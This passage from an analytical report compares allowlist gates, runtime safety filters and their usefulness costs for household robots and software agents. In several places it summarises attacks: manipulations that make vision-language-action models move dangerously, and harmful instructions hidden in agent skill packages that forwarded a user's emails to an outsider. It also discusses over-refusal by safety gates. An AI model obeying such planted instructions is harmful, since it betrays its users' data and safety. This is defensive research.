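Checking plans one step at a time made these models flag too many harmless actions, such as the robot approaching a bin or switching on a second light. If half the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's scores imply that it flagged about 7 percent of harmless plans when it processed them whole and 43 percent with PROTEA. In a home, where nearly all plans are harmless, almost every alarm would be false.

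PROTEA's memory is worth keeping even if its judge is not, because a gate with state conditions needs a record of what is in the cup and what is in the microwave. The gate can apply fixed conditions to that record without using a model to judge whether a step seems malicious. However, PROTEA's language model only predicts what each action did, so the record will be wrong if the robot spills half the bleach on the counter. A robot would have to correct the record with its sensors and treat anything it had not recently checked as unknown.

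Altaweel and colleagues also found that their judges often missed one kind of harm, the loss of important items such as keys, wallets and phones. Throwing something away is an ordinary action, so the judge has to recognise that the particular object matters to somebody. An allowlist doesn't require that judgement, because if the robot may throw away only food scraps and empty packaging, keys, wallets and phones are safe by default.

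In a demonstration, though, a real robot put a box containing medicine in the bin. Limiting it to throwing away "empty packaging" would have protected the medicine only if the robot had looked in the box first.

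## Robots without named actions, and lists that name the wrong thing

A gate checks the name of an object, which other software has assigned from a camera image. If that software has mistaken a full box of medicine for empty packaging, the gate might receive discard(packaging, kitchen bin). It then approves throwing away packaging, and the robot throws away the medicine. The proof for AuthGuard-R assumes that this does not happen.

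### A perfect list and an imperfect camera

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers have found and deleted the 6 harmful pairs on the kitchen's allowlist, so that every remaining entry is harmless. Over a year, the planner proposes picking up 10,000 objects. Of these, 200 are things the list leaves out for good reason, such as the bread knife and the drain cleaner. The perception software gives 3 percent of objects the wrong name, and half of those wrong names are on the list. The number of forbidden objects the robot picks up is then

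200 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 3.

Three times a year, the robot picks up something it should not touch, even though the list is perfect and the gate has worked every time. Of the 9,800 permitted objects, 147 get a wrong name that isn't on the list, so the gate refuses them. Another 147 get the name of a different permitted object, along with that object's limits. If a wine glass is labelled as a mug, the robot might grip it with the force allowed for a mug.

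If the software reports a confidence with each label, the gate can reject labels below, say, 90 percent. Suppose this threshold rejects 80 percent of the wrong labels and 10 percent of the right ones.

| Per year | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| forbidden objects picked up | 3 | 0.6 |
| permitted objects refused | 147 | 1,215 |

The threshold prevents 2.4 forbidden pickups a year and causes 1,068 more refusals, or about three a day. That is 445 refusals for each pickup prevented, which may be worth it for drain cleaner but not for a second sponge. A designer could set a different threshold for each entry, but each threshold would have to depend on what else the object might be. If the software labels drain cleaner as lemonade, the gate applies the threshold for lemonade. Drain cleaner comes in similar bottles, so lemonade needs a high threshold.

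Instead of refusing, the robot could look again from another angle. This helps if a hand or a reflection was in the way, but not if somebody has poured the drain cleaner into a lemonade bottle, because it will look like lemonade from every angle.

A threshold also needs confidence figures that match how often the model is right. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a measure of this, the expected calibration error, in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of research on models that turn images and instructions into movement. Testers group predictions by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 8,000 labels have an average confidence of 98 percent and 97 percent of them are right, while 2,000 have an average confidence of 80 percent and only 60 percent are right.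 The error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 percentage points. A low error on a test set is reassuring only for objects like those in the test, and people also bring home objects that are unlike them.

Conditions on the state of the room depend on perception as well. In tests reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), Google's planning model for robots correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame belonged to 57.4 percent of the time. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot pouring 50 millilitres a second would pour an extra 48 millilitres if it stopped 0.96 seconds late, enough to make a nearly full cup overflow.

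### Motor commands have no entry to look up

A vision-language-action model drives the motors directly, so even perfect labels would leave the gate with nothing to compare. Li and colleagues write such a model as

π(*a*ₜ | *o*, *l*),

which is the probability of each possible action *a* at time *t*, given everything the robot has observed so far, *o*, and the instruction, *l*. The action is a set of numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a version that runs on the robot itself, gives the output as "Robot actions as numerical values". For one arm, an action might consist of seven numbers: three for how far to shift the gripper, three for how far to turn it, and one for how wide to open it. Many models predict a chunk, meaning a short series of future actions, from a single observation.

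As with the entry "move the arm to this position", the same seven numbers can belong to a harmless task or a harmful one. Some models choose each number from a fixed set of values, so their possible actions technically form a closed list. But if each number can take 256 values, the list contains 256⁷, or about 72 quadrillion, actions, and nearly all of them are harmless in some positions and dangerous in others. Restricting a robot to that list would therefore do little to prevent harm.

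The gate could instead check the instruction against a list that includes "put the cup in the sink" but not "put the cup in the oven". In the formula, though, the instruction only partly determines the action. The same instruction leads to different movements when the camera image changes, and it can do so even when the image stays the same, because the model specifies probabilities for actions.

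A model can also follow the image instead of the approved sentence when the two conflict, a failure Li and colleagues describe as linguistic blindness. For example, a model that has mostly practised putting cups in sinks might put a cup in the sink whatever the approved sentence was.

A skill's name doesn't guarantee its result, either. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google DeepMind's tests of its vision-language-action model on Apollo, a humanoid robot. Apollo succeeded in 68.4 percent of attempts to pick up objects from a table and 45.7 percent of attempts to pick them up from the floor. With a different pair of hands, it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. These figures don't distinguish harmless failures, such as a loose bulb, from harmful ones, such as a broken bulb. But an allowlist that contains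 "screw in the light bulb" permits every attempt, including the 64 percent that fail.

The model may also divide an approved instruction into smaller steps. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, uses the example of packing a suitcase for London. The planner checks the weather forecast and sends the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The vision-language-action model splits this into steps such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may split those again into movements such as closing the gripper. A gate that checked only the planner's instruction would not check any of these steps. People can read the steps, which makes the robot easier to understand, but the model still has to turn the text into numbers, so approving the text would not approve the movement.

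Li and colleagues also document attacks that use wording, altered images or objects placed in the room to make these models move a robot dangerously or freeze, sometimes while their text output is a refusal. They find that most known attacks have no principled countermeasure, most defences lack formal guarantees, and most evaluations were done only in simulation. There is good reason to doubt that approving text is enough, but there is much less evidence about how well the alternatives work on real robots.

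### Permitting positions, speeds and forces

Default-deny can work without names. A gate can permit a set of physical states and refuse any movement that would leave it. For putting the leftovers away, the set might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Quantity | Permitted | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| position of the gripper | above the table and counter, and inside the refrigerator | reaching over the stove |
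| speed | up to 25 cm a second | a hard blow |
| contact force | up to 30 newtons | forcing the door shut on an obstacle |
| grip load | up to 15 newtons | crushing a glass |
| tilt of the container | up to 20 degrees | tipping out the soup |

Factories already use limits like these. The standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 cover force limits, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops. Li and colleagues conclude that a vision-language-action model cannot run a factory robot without such mechanisms.

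Whether a limit is an allowlist depends on how it is worded. A rule to keep 10 centimetres away from every known obstacle is a denylist of places. If the camera misses a vase behind a cereal box, the rule doesn't protect it. An allowlist would let the arm enter only space that the sensors have confirmed to be empty. The arm couldn't reach behind the cereal box until the robot had looked there, which would protect the vase but make the robot slower.

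### How a filter keeps the arm inside the limits

A runtime filter checks each motor command before it reaches the motors and changes it if necessary. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive inside the permitted set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Suppose the permitted region ends at the edge of the stove, and let *h* be the gripper's distance from that edge in centimetres. The filter requires

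*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ = 0.2, a command may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance. At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. It calculates *h* from the sensor readings.
2. It predicts what *h* would be after the model's command.
3. If the prediction satisfies the inequality, it passes the command on unchanged.
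4. If not, it substitutes the closest command that does.

Here is how four commands might go:

| Distance from the edge | Model's command | Largest move allowed towards the stove | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 cm | 5.0 cm towards the stove | 2.0 cm | moves 2.0 cm |
| 8.0 cm | 1.0 cm towards the stove | 1.6 cm | moves 1.0 cm |
| 7.0 cm | 5.0 cm towards the stove | 1.4 cm | moves 1.4 cm |
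| 5.6 cm | 2.0 cm away from it | 1.1 cm | moves 2.0 cm away |

If the model kept moving the gripper towards the stove, the gripper would still be 1.1 centimetres from the edge after ten steps. It would never cross, because each step covers only a fifth of the remaining distance. The filter doesn't change commands that are within the limit, and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes control barrier functions as fast and minimally invasive.

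The example assumes that the arm can stop instantly, which a heavy arm cannot. An arm moving at 1 metre a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 centimetres to stop. If it is 8 centimetres from the edge, it is already too late. The formula therefore has to subtract the stopping distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

where *d* is the distance to the edge, *v* the speed towards it and *b* the braking rate. Here *h* is 8 − 10 = −2 centimetres, so the arm is outside the set of safe states although the gripper is still inside the permitted region.

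Another design switches to a backup controller, a simple program that engineers have verified, such as one that brakes and then holds still. Before each command, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot carried it out and then handed control to the backup. The robot may proceed only if the whole predicted path stays within the permitted set, so every move it makes leaves it a known way to stop safely. If the same arm is 12 centimetres from the edge, a command to continue at full speed for a twentieth of a second would bring it to 7 centimetres, too close to stop in time. The filter blocks the command and starts the backup instead, and the arm stops 2 centimetres short of the edge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) lists this approach, known as model-predictive shielding, alongside barrier functions as a method that can in theory correct any controller.

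A filter can guarantee that the arm stays within its limit only if the sensors report the arm's position correctly, the predictions match how the arm really moves, and there is always a safe command to choose. Some filters add a slack variable, which lets the robot exceed the limit a little when no safe command is left. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for vision-language-action models, includes this term in its description of the standard filter. The slack variable keeps the arm moving, but the filter no longer strictly enforces the limit. Under default-deny, the robot should switch to its backup instead.

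*LIBERO-Safety* treats action-by-action filtering as a poor match for models that predict a chunk of several actions at once, so its filter corrects the whole chunk before the robot begins it. On a real robot, this steered the arm around a bottle and still let it finish the task. However, the distances the filter used can be out of date before the chunk ends. During a half-second chunk, a child's hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 50 centimetres. The robot would also need a faster check that runs during the chunk.

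Filters can also interfere with the task. Li and colleagues warn that repeated corrections can push the arm into situations unlike those in the model's training data, which often lowers the success rate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* shows a filter that kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also kept it from lifting the bag.

Spilling is hard to express as a distance or a speed, so that filter uses a neural network to estimate safety from camera images. If the network learns only to sort states into "spilled" and "not spilled", *h* barely changes until the spill is about to happen, when it may be too late for any command to prevent it. The paper therefore argues for training on a measure that changes gradually as the danger grows. This gives earlier warning, but the inequality protects the contents of the bag only if the network estimates *h* correctly.

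### What physical limits miss

The robot could pour the drain cleaner from the lemonade bottle into a glass without breaking any of its limits. The task permits tilting a bottle of lemonade, and the gripper stays above the counter, moves at 5 centimetres a second and holds the bottle with 10 newtons. Somebody may then drink what it poured. Li and colleagues describe the fast layer that applies such limits as "semantically blind". It would also allow the robot to hand one person's pills to someone else, or to put a passport in the bin.

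Designers can recover some of the meaning by turning it into geometry. In an example from Li and colleagues, a language model can translate "Stay away from laptop" into a rule that the gripper must always keep a set distance from the laptop. A filter can then enforce the rule many times a second. But the filter still depends on other software to identify the laptop, and it won't protect a laptop labelled as a tray. Some distinctions, such as the one between drain cleaner and lemonade, also can't be expressed as a distance, speed or force.

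### Which layer a list can govern

Many recent robots have a planner that issues instructions in words and a learned model that carries them out. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the planner selects the current subtask and the learned model determines how to execute it. Hansen and Xu describe a similar arrangement for Google's models, in which developers declare vision-language-action models or navigation functions as tools for the planner to call. In one demonstration, the planner used the navigation and arm functions of Spot, the robot dog, to fetch a popcorn snack.

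This was still the pattern in November 2026, when Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a newer vision-language-action model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* describes a reasoning model that plans the actions and a separate component that generates the movement commands. Each layer of such a robot needs a different kind of limit:

| Layer | What it produces | What can limit it |
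|---|---|---|
| planner | text or a function call, such as "place the container on the shelf" | an allowlist of skills, objects and places |
| learned skill | positions, speeds or forces, as numbers | a filter with a permitted set of states |
| motors and brakes | physical movement | hardware limits and an emergency stop |

A list of approved tools controls very little if one of the tools accepts any sentence as an instruction. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the planner calls the vision-language-action model as a single tool and sends it open-vocabulary instructions. An allowlist that contained this tool would permit everything the model can do, much like the "Any other action" function in Steinberg and Gal's interface, so the gate has to check each instruction as well as the tool being called.

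How well an allowlist can check an instruction depends on the instruction's form. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) compares three forms. Ordinary language is flexible but can be ambiguous, code is precise but brittle, and a picture of the desired result is detailed but takes a lot of computation to generate. A picture would be the hardest to check against a list because it contains no names.

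The subtasks in *HiVLA* (2026) suit a list well because each typically pairs a basic skill, such as "pick" or "place", with a single target object, like the pairs in the invented kitchen. A gate could look up each pair in the list, and ordinary code could then write the sentence for the vision-language-action model, so the planner never words an instruction itself. This might also improve reliability. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) says a good planner should learn from experience which commands its vision-language-action model can follow, and eventually give only those. A fixed set of tested sentences would limit the planner to such commands from the start, even if someone had manipulated it.

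An allowlist restricts a robot more effectively when each skill has its own network. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025) describes a humanoid with a library of separately trained skills. GPT-4o plans a sequence of skills, and the software runs the network for each one in turn. If the gate doesn't permit a throwing skill, the network trained to throw never runs. With one vision-language-action model for everything, the network that picks up a cup may also be able to throw it, and only the approved sentence steers it towards picking up rather than throwing. The humanoid's designers count it as an advantage that the planner can use a newly trained skill immediately, but under default-deny somebody would have to approve the skill first.

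Google DeepMind recommends three layers of protection for its own models: a reasoning model to assess the meaning of actions, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The reasoning layer relies on a model's judgement instead of a list. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures among other things whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls. These refusals are useful, but they come from the same planner that an attacker would try to manipulate. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the planner's model card, tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Because the planner outputs text, a developer could put a gate between it and the tools without retraining either model.

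Learned skills also take much longer to review. UA.News reports that Apollo robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 assembled car components in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96 percent success rate, so one attempt in 25 failed even in repetitive work. In the invented kitchen, reviewers test each pair for ten minutes. If that allows 20 attempts and none causes harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 harmless attempts. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours for one pair and 7,500 hours for all 300.

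The results would apply only to the network the reviewers tested. Li and colleagues warn of safety drift, in which an update changes behaviour that used to be safe. After an update, the list may still contain "pick up the wine glass", but the robot may grip the glass differently. An entry for a learned skill should therefore specify the model version, and the gate should block the skill after an update until somebody retests it.

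## What an allowlist costs in usefulness

If a gate blocks "pick up the wine glass" after a software update until somebody retests the skill, the robot won't break a wine glass, but it won't clear the table either. Four measures describe what such refusals cost:

- Coverage is the share of legitimate requests that the list lets the robot complete.
- The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless, legitimate actions that the gate blocks.
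- Task completion is the share of legitimate tasks that the robot finishes. It also depends on how capable the robot is, so testers compare it with the gate on and off.
- Delay is the time that the gate's checks, the planner's new attempts and any questions to the user add.

Coverage gives more weight to the tasks people ask for most. If *p*ᵢ is the share of requests that are for task *i*, the coverage of a list *L* is

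*C*(*L*) = sum of *p*ᵢ over every task *i* in *L*.

A low false-refusal rate doesn't measure coverage if testers tried only the tasks that the list's author had in mind. Suppose a manufacturer writes a list for 50 tasks and tests it on the same 50. If the list is correct, the test will produce no false refusals, however many other tasks families later ask for. The three AEROS tasks that the robot completed in every trial were this kind of test, because the packages already contained every skill the tasks needed. To estimate coverage, testers need requests from people who haven't seen the list.

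Records from robots already in homes would help measure how much usefulness an allowlist takes away, but they would increasingly understate the loss. If a robot has refused three times to put away the butter dish, the family will probably stop asking. New refusals then stop appearing in the records, even though a person still has to do the task.

### What people do at home

Few people have lived with a general-purpose robot, so there is little record of what people ask one to do. The best substitutes are surveys of what people want from a robot and videos of what they do themselves.

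*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,461 people in the United States about 2,090 activities taken from studies of how people spend their time and from the advice site WikiHow. Each respondent rated a batch of activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest.

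Survey respondents wanted robots to help with a very wide range of activities. The average score was 5.16 out of 10, so even if the 100 most popular activities had each scored 10, they would account for only 9 percent of all points given. A short allowlist would leave out most of what people said they wanted, though the survey did not ask how often they wanted it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues then defined 1,000 of the activities, mostly the most popular ones, as tasks for a simulated robot. The definitions use 2,964 kinds of object, most of which appear in only a few activities. Cleaning rust off the bottom of an iron, for example, takes emery paper, which someone writing an allowlist could easily forget. With 2,964 kinds of object, the invented kitchen's 12 skills would make 35,568 skill-object pairs instead of 2,400.

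A single home would need fewer, because some of the activities take place in restaurants, offices and shops. But the collection also leaves out things that people do at home, such as feeding a cat, because Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped activities that their simulator could not handle and all those that involve other people or live animals.

Videos of people in their own kitchens show how often they do each thing. *Rescaling Egocentric Vision* introduced EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of 100 hours of unscripted video from head-mounted cameras in 45 kitchens. Annotators labelled each action with a verb and a noun, such as "open" and "drawer". *Multi-Modal Temporal Convolutional Network for Anticipating Actions in Egocentric Videos* (2021) gives the total as 89,977 actions and counts how many of the verbs and nouns are rare:

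| | Total | Common (about 80% of actions) | Rare (about 20% of actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| verbs | 97 | 11 | 86 |
| nouns | 300 | 72 | 228 |

*EgoViT* (2023) also reports that the commonest classes make up 80 percent of the actions.

About a fifth of the actions have a rare verb and about a fifth have a rare noun, so roughly 60 to 80 percent have neither. An author could cover those actions by listing all 792 combinations of the 11 common verbs and 72 common nouns. The training videos contain 3,806 different verb-noun pairs, so covering the rest would take at least 3,014 more entries.

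The number of pairs also grows as researchers film more. An older edition of the collection had about 39,000 clips, and its training videos contained 2,513 pairs, according to *Learning to Recognize Actions on Objects in Egocentric Video with Attention Dictionaries* (2021). A list of all those pairs would have lacked at least 1,293 of the pairs in the new edition. Part of the increase comes from closer labelling, since annotators marked 54 percent more actions per minute in the new edition, but a robot's gate would also have to handle the actions that the first annotators skipped.

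Homes also differ in layout and food. For *HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025), nine people recorded everything they did in their kitchens for at least three days. They followed 69 recipes and used 558 ingredients. Their kitchens had between 31 and 62 fixtures each, counting every counter, cupboard, drawer and large appliance. An allowlist entry such as "put the cup in the third drawer" would be useless in another home. "Put the cup in a cupboard" would work in both, but it would not distinguish the cupboard with the glasses from the one with the bleach.

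The average action in these recordings lasted two seconds, so a single request to a robot could involve dozens of actions. The recordings are therefore better evidence of how many pairs a list needs than of how many requests it would cover.

### How coverage grows with the length of the list

The following model of requests is an illustration with invented figures. A family can ask for any of 10,000 tasks, and the chance that a request is for a particular task is proportional to 1/rank. The family therefore asks for the commonest task twice as often as the second commonest, and 100 times as often as the hundredth. A list of the *n* commonest tasks has coverage

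*C*(*n*) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000).

At 20 requests a day, the results are:

| Tasks on the list | Coverage | Refusals per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 14.0 |
| 100 | 53% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7 |
| 3,760 | 90% | 2.0 |

The first 100 entries cover more than half of all requests, and the next 900 add only 23 percentage points. The family would ask for the thousandth task about once every 16 months, but a reviewer has to check that entry as carefully as the one for making coffee. Even with 1,000 entries, the robot refuses about five requests a day.

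The result depends heavily on how quickly the frequency of requests falls with a task's rank. If frequency were proportional to 1/rank^1.5, the 1,000 most common tasks would cover 98 percent of requests, and the robot would refuse one about every three days. If it were proportional to 1/√rank, the same list would cover only 31 percent, and the robot would refuse about 14 requests a day.

EPIC-KITCHENS-100 provides a partial check on the 1/rank rule. If nouns followed the rule, the 72 most common of the 300 would make up 77 percent of actions, close to the actual 80 percent. The 11 most common of the 97 verbs would make up 59 percent under the rule, but they actually make up 80 percent. Requests to a robot may follow a different pattern, but the comparison suggests that a few skills can cover most actions, while the variety of objects is much harder to cover.

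An allowlist that names only skills would make the robot only slightly less useful, but it would also let the robot put a bread knife in a cot. Naming the permitted objects as well prevents this, but it causes most of the refusals. A compromise is to name categories of objects. "Pick up a mug" covers mugs bought after the list was written, provided the robot can recognise them and no mug needs special treatment.

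### Jobs with many steps

The model applies to whole tasks, which suits a list of task templates. A list of skills and objects has to cover every step of a task. If it covers each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, the robot can finish a task of *k* steps with probability *q*ᵏ. A list that blocks one step in 50 (*q* = 0.98) therefore lets the robot finish about 82 percent of ten-step tasks. With *q* = 0.95, the robot can finish only about 60 percent of them.

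Assuming independence is pessimistic, because real gaps in the allowlist probably cluster to some extent. Someone who takes up baking might bring home a loaf tin, a dough scraper and a proving basket in the same week, and all three would affect the same task. If every blocked step fell in a different task, 20 percent of tasks would fail, slightly more than the 18 percent calculated. If the blocked steps all fell in the same few tasks, as few as 2 percent would fail.

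The planner may also find a permitted substitute for a blocked step. If the sponge isn't on the list, it can propose wiping the table with a cloth. If it found substitutes for half the blocked steps, the effective value of *q* would rise to 0.99, and the robot could finish 90 percent of ten-step tasks. Each substitute takes time, though, and the robot might have to cross the room to fetch the cloth.

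### Measured costs in software agents

Several research groups have built default-deny systems for software agents and measured some of these costs.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts the programs through which an agent reads files, fetches web pages and uses other tools. Each program runs in an isolated container and starts with no permissions. A manifest lists the capabilities the program needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network, and the system blocks the rest.

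Language models wrote the manifests from each program's source code and documentation. To check them, two of the researchers wrote their own manifests for 48 programs, deciding for each of 17 capabilities whether the program needed it. The two sets agreed on 787 of the 816 decisions, or 96.4 percent, but 20 of the 48 model-written manifests contained at least one error.

Errors compound here as they do in tasks with many steps. If errors were independent, about 54 percent of the manifests (0.964¹⁷) would have no errors. The actual share was 58 percent. Of the 29 errors, 23 were omissions, which under default-deny would block something the program needs to do.

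Bühler and colleagues also asked the developers of 96 tool programs to review the automatic manifests. About three quarters did not reply. Of the 21 who reached a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest. None pointed out a missing capability, but a developer who glances at a list may not notice an omission until something stops working.

The checks added less than a millisecond to each operation, and the containers added up to about 0.4 seconds when a program started. Approval by the user takes much longer, because the user has to approve the particular folders and web addresses that a program may use, and approve them again for each run if they change. Bühler and colleagues did not measure how long approval takes or how many legitimate tasks the agents could still complete.

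The system stopped attacks that tried to access files or web addresses outside the permissions, but it did not stop one that redirected cryptocurrency payments through a permitted tool.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did measure task completion in *SkillGuard*. Their system controls packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. Developers also call these packages skills, though they are much larger than robot skills such as "pick up" or "open". Each package has a manifest of permissions, and the gate blocks any action that needs a permission not listed there.

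They tested 50 packages with three terminal agents, each running on a small, inexpensive model. An attacker had added harmful instructions to each package. The table shows the results when these instructions were worded to look like part of the normal work.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without gate → with gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without gate → with gate | Average time per run, without gate → with gate |
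|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78.0% → 54.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% | 258 → 343 seconds |
| Codex CLI | 24.0% → 6.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% | 190 → 365 seconds |
| Claude Code | 4.0% → 2.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% | 338 → 193 seconds |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 87.1% → 80.6% | – |

For attacks with blunter wording, the overall success rate fell from 36.7 to 18.0 percent.

All the lost tasks came from Codex, which completed 32 of 41 with the gate and 40 without it. Codex also tended to make a new plan after each refusal, which nearly doubled its running time. Claude Code got faster because it usually stopped when the gate blocked something. The same allowlist can therefore reduce usefulness by very different amounts, depending on how the planner reacts to a refusal.

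Two researchers wrote each manifest after reading the package's instructions, and they were allowed to run the harmless version first. The lists were therefore designed for these tasks, yet the gate still kept Codex from completing a fifth of them. The attack may account for some of the loss, because Pan and colleagues counted completed tasks in runs that also contained the harmful instructions. The drop from 87.1 to 80.6 percent does not show how the agents would do on tasks the two researchers had not seen.

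Pan and colleagues also report that their categories cover 99.93 percent of the files, web pages and other resources they identified in 1,260 published packages. Coverage here means that the permission system has a name for almost everything a package might use, but a manifest still has to grant each permission. A robot's allowlist could likewise have a name for every object in the house without permitting the robot to touch any of them.

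Many of the permissions were also broad. In one successful attack, the harmful instructions forwarded every email in the inbox to an outsider, using the same permissions that the package needed to send ordinary messages. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting such permissions to particular web addresses. That would have stopped some attacks but also blocked any legitimate address the author had forgotten to list.

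*SkillScope* compares two ways of removing excessive permissions from such packages. The first deletes every action that was excessive for at least one task. The second keeps those actions but allows each one only when the current task calls for it. With the first method, an agent could complete 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. With the second, it completed all 249, and the number of times it took an action its task did not justify fell from 472 to 54.

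Deleting an action is much like leaving it off a standing list, so this result favours permissions written for each task. But all 249 tasks came from packages with excessive actions, where deletion was especially likely to remove something useful. The limits were also made by editing the packages' instructions and scripts, and agents sometimes overlooked them, which partly explains the remaining 54 cases. A separate gate would have enforced the limits more strictly, which might have blocked some legitimate work.

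### What the software results mean for robots

The percentages don't apply to robots. Bühler and colleagues could generate manifests because a program's source code shows which files and connections it uses, and a kitchen has no comparable document. The permissions in both systems were also broad, like robot entries that name only a skill. Entries that named individual objects would probably cause more refusals. After a refusal, a robot may have to put down what it is holding and drive across the room before it can try something else, which a software agent can do within seconds.

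Two of the findings should apply to robots. Small errors in a list add up over a task with many steps, and some planners recover from refusals much better than others. By training the planner to look for permitted alternatives, a manufacturer could reduce the loss of usefulness without changing the allowlist.

The alternatives to an allowlist can reduce a robot's usefulness more than an allowlist does. RoboSafe, which has no list of approved actions, blocked most of the safe instructions in the household benchmark.

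### When a refusal costs little

Defenders of default-deny reply that a robot that does 100 tasks reliably may be more useful than one that does 10,000 unreliably. In the 1/rank model, a robot that attempts only the 100 most common tasks and succeeds 95 percent of the time completes about half of all requests (0.53 × 0.95 = 0.50). A robot that attempts every request would have to succeed at half of them to match that, and people would have to clean up after its failures on the other half.

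Refusing 9,900 tasks doesn't make a robot better at the other 100, so we shouldn't attribute the first robot's reliability in this comparison to the list. The manufacturer could train and test the robot thoroughly on the 100 most common tasks and still let it attempt the rest. How much the list reduces the robot's usefulness depends on what would happen if the robot attempted the tasks it refuses.

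Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a success saves the user *v* minutes, and a failure costs *c* minutes. The attempt is worthwhile on average only if

*p* > *c* / (*v* + *c*).

If a success saves ten minutes and a failure takes half an hour to clean up, the robot has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to save time overall. If a failure wastes only one minute, a success rate above about 9 percent is enough.

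Apollo, the humanoid robot that Google DeepMind tested, failed in most of its attempts to pick objects up from the floor and to screw in a light bulb. A user would lose more if the robot refused to pick up a sock than if it refused to change a bulb, because it can try again after dropping a sock, but a broken bulb takes a long time to clean up. The developers chose these tasks for testing, and success rates on tasks the robot has never practised are probably lower.

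Earlier robots were much less capable. In one trial by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a real robot tried to collect rubbish in a mock apartment and succeeded in only about 22 percent of 27 runs, even though a person chose each of its actions. Grasping caused about 40 percent of the failures. The owner of such a robot would have lost little if an allowlist had kept it from trying most other jobs.

As robots improve, the list blocks more tasks that they could otherwise complete. The next table, also an illustration, assumes tasks of ten steps and a list that covers each step with probability 0.98, independently of whether the robot can perform it.

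| Robot's success rate per step | Tasks completed without the list | Tasks completed with the list | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 28% | 6 |
| 95% | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 17 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 81% | 18 |

A clumsy robot would have failed at many of the tasks that the list blocks. A capable robot would have completed most of them.

An allowlist also blocks many easy tasks because nobody has approved them. A robot that can pick up the sugar bowl can probably pick up the butter dish, so refusing the butter dish loses almost the full value of the task. Up to a fifth of the actions in EPIC-KITCHENS-100 combine a common verb with a rare noun, and a robot that had mastered the verb could probably manage many of them. The defenders' reply therefore works well for unfamiliar skills but less well for unfamiliar objects. A list that reduces usefulness only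 slightly when the robot drops one object in ten will reduce it a good deal more when the robot drops one in a thousand, unless somebody keeps adding to the list.

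## Who keeps the list in a household?

In a factory or a hospital, adding entries to a robot's list can be part of somebody's job. At home, whoever set up the app has to do it, and that person may be at work when the robot won't handle a new butter dish because it isn't on the list.

An allowlist is easiest to keep where the objects stay much the same, a trained person maintains the list, everyone knows who may give the robot orders, and a refusal does little harm. A humanoid called Figure 02 worked under conditions like these at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes how it fetched sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot in 2025. BMW added safety barriers and partitions. A single task template could probably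 have covered nearly all of this work. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the integration, commissioning, operation, maintenance and decommissioning of industrial robot installations, and a professional could check the list at each of these stages.

Patients and visitors make a hospital corridor less orderly, but the delivery robot in the AuthGuard-R example has fixed stops, an operator who signs its missions and a supervisor for the riskier ones. If the robot refuses a delivery, a porter can carry the package.

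| What a list needs | Factory or warehouse | Hospital corridor | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable objects | the same parts or boxes every day | standard packages and stations, changing crowds | new food, toys and appliances all the time |
| a trained administrator | an engineer | an operator and a supervisor | usually nobody |
| clear authority | job roles | job roles and signed orders | depends on the family and on who is in the room |
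| a tolerable cost of refusal | a worker steps in | a porter steps in | the chore waits, or a resident does it |

The effect of leaving an action off the list varies a great deal between homes. A healthy adult whose robot won't pick up a dropped phone can bend down and get it. Someone who can't bend down may have bought the robot for that purpose, and may also be the person least able to maintain its list.

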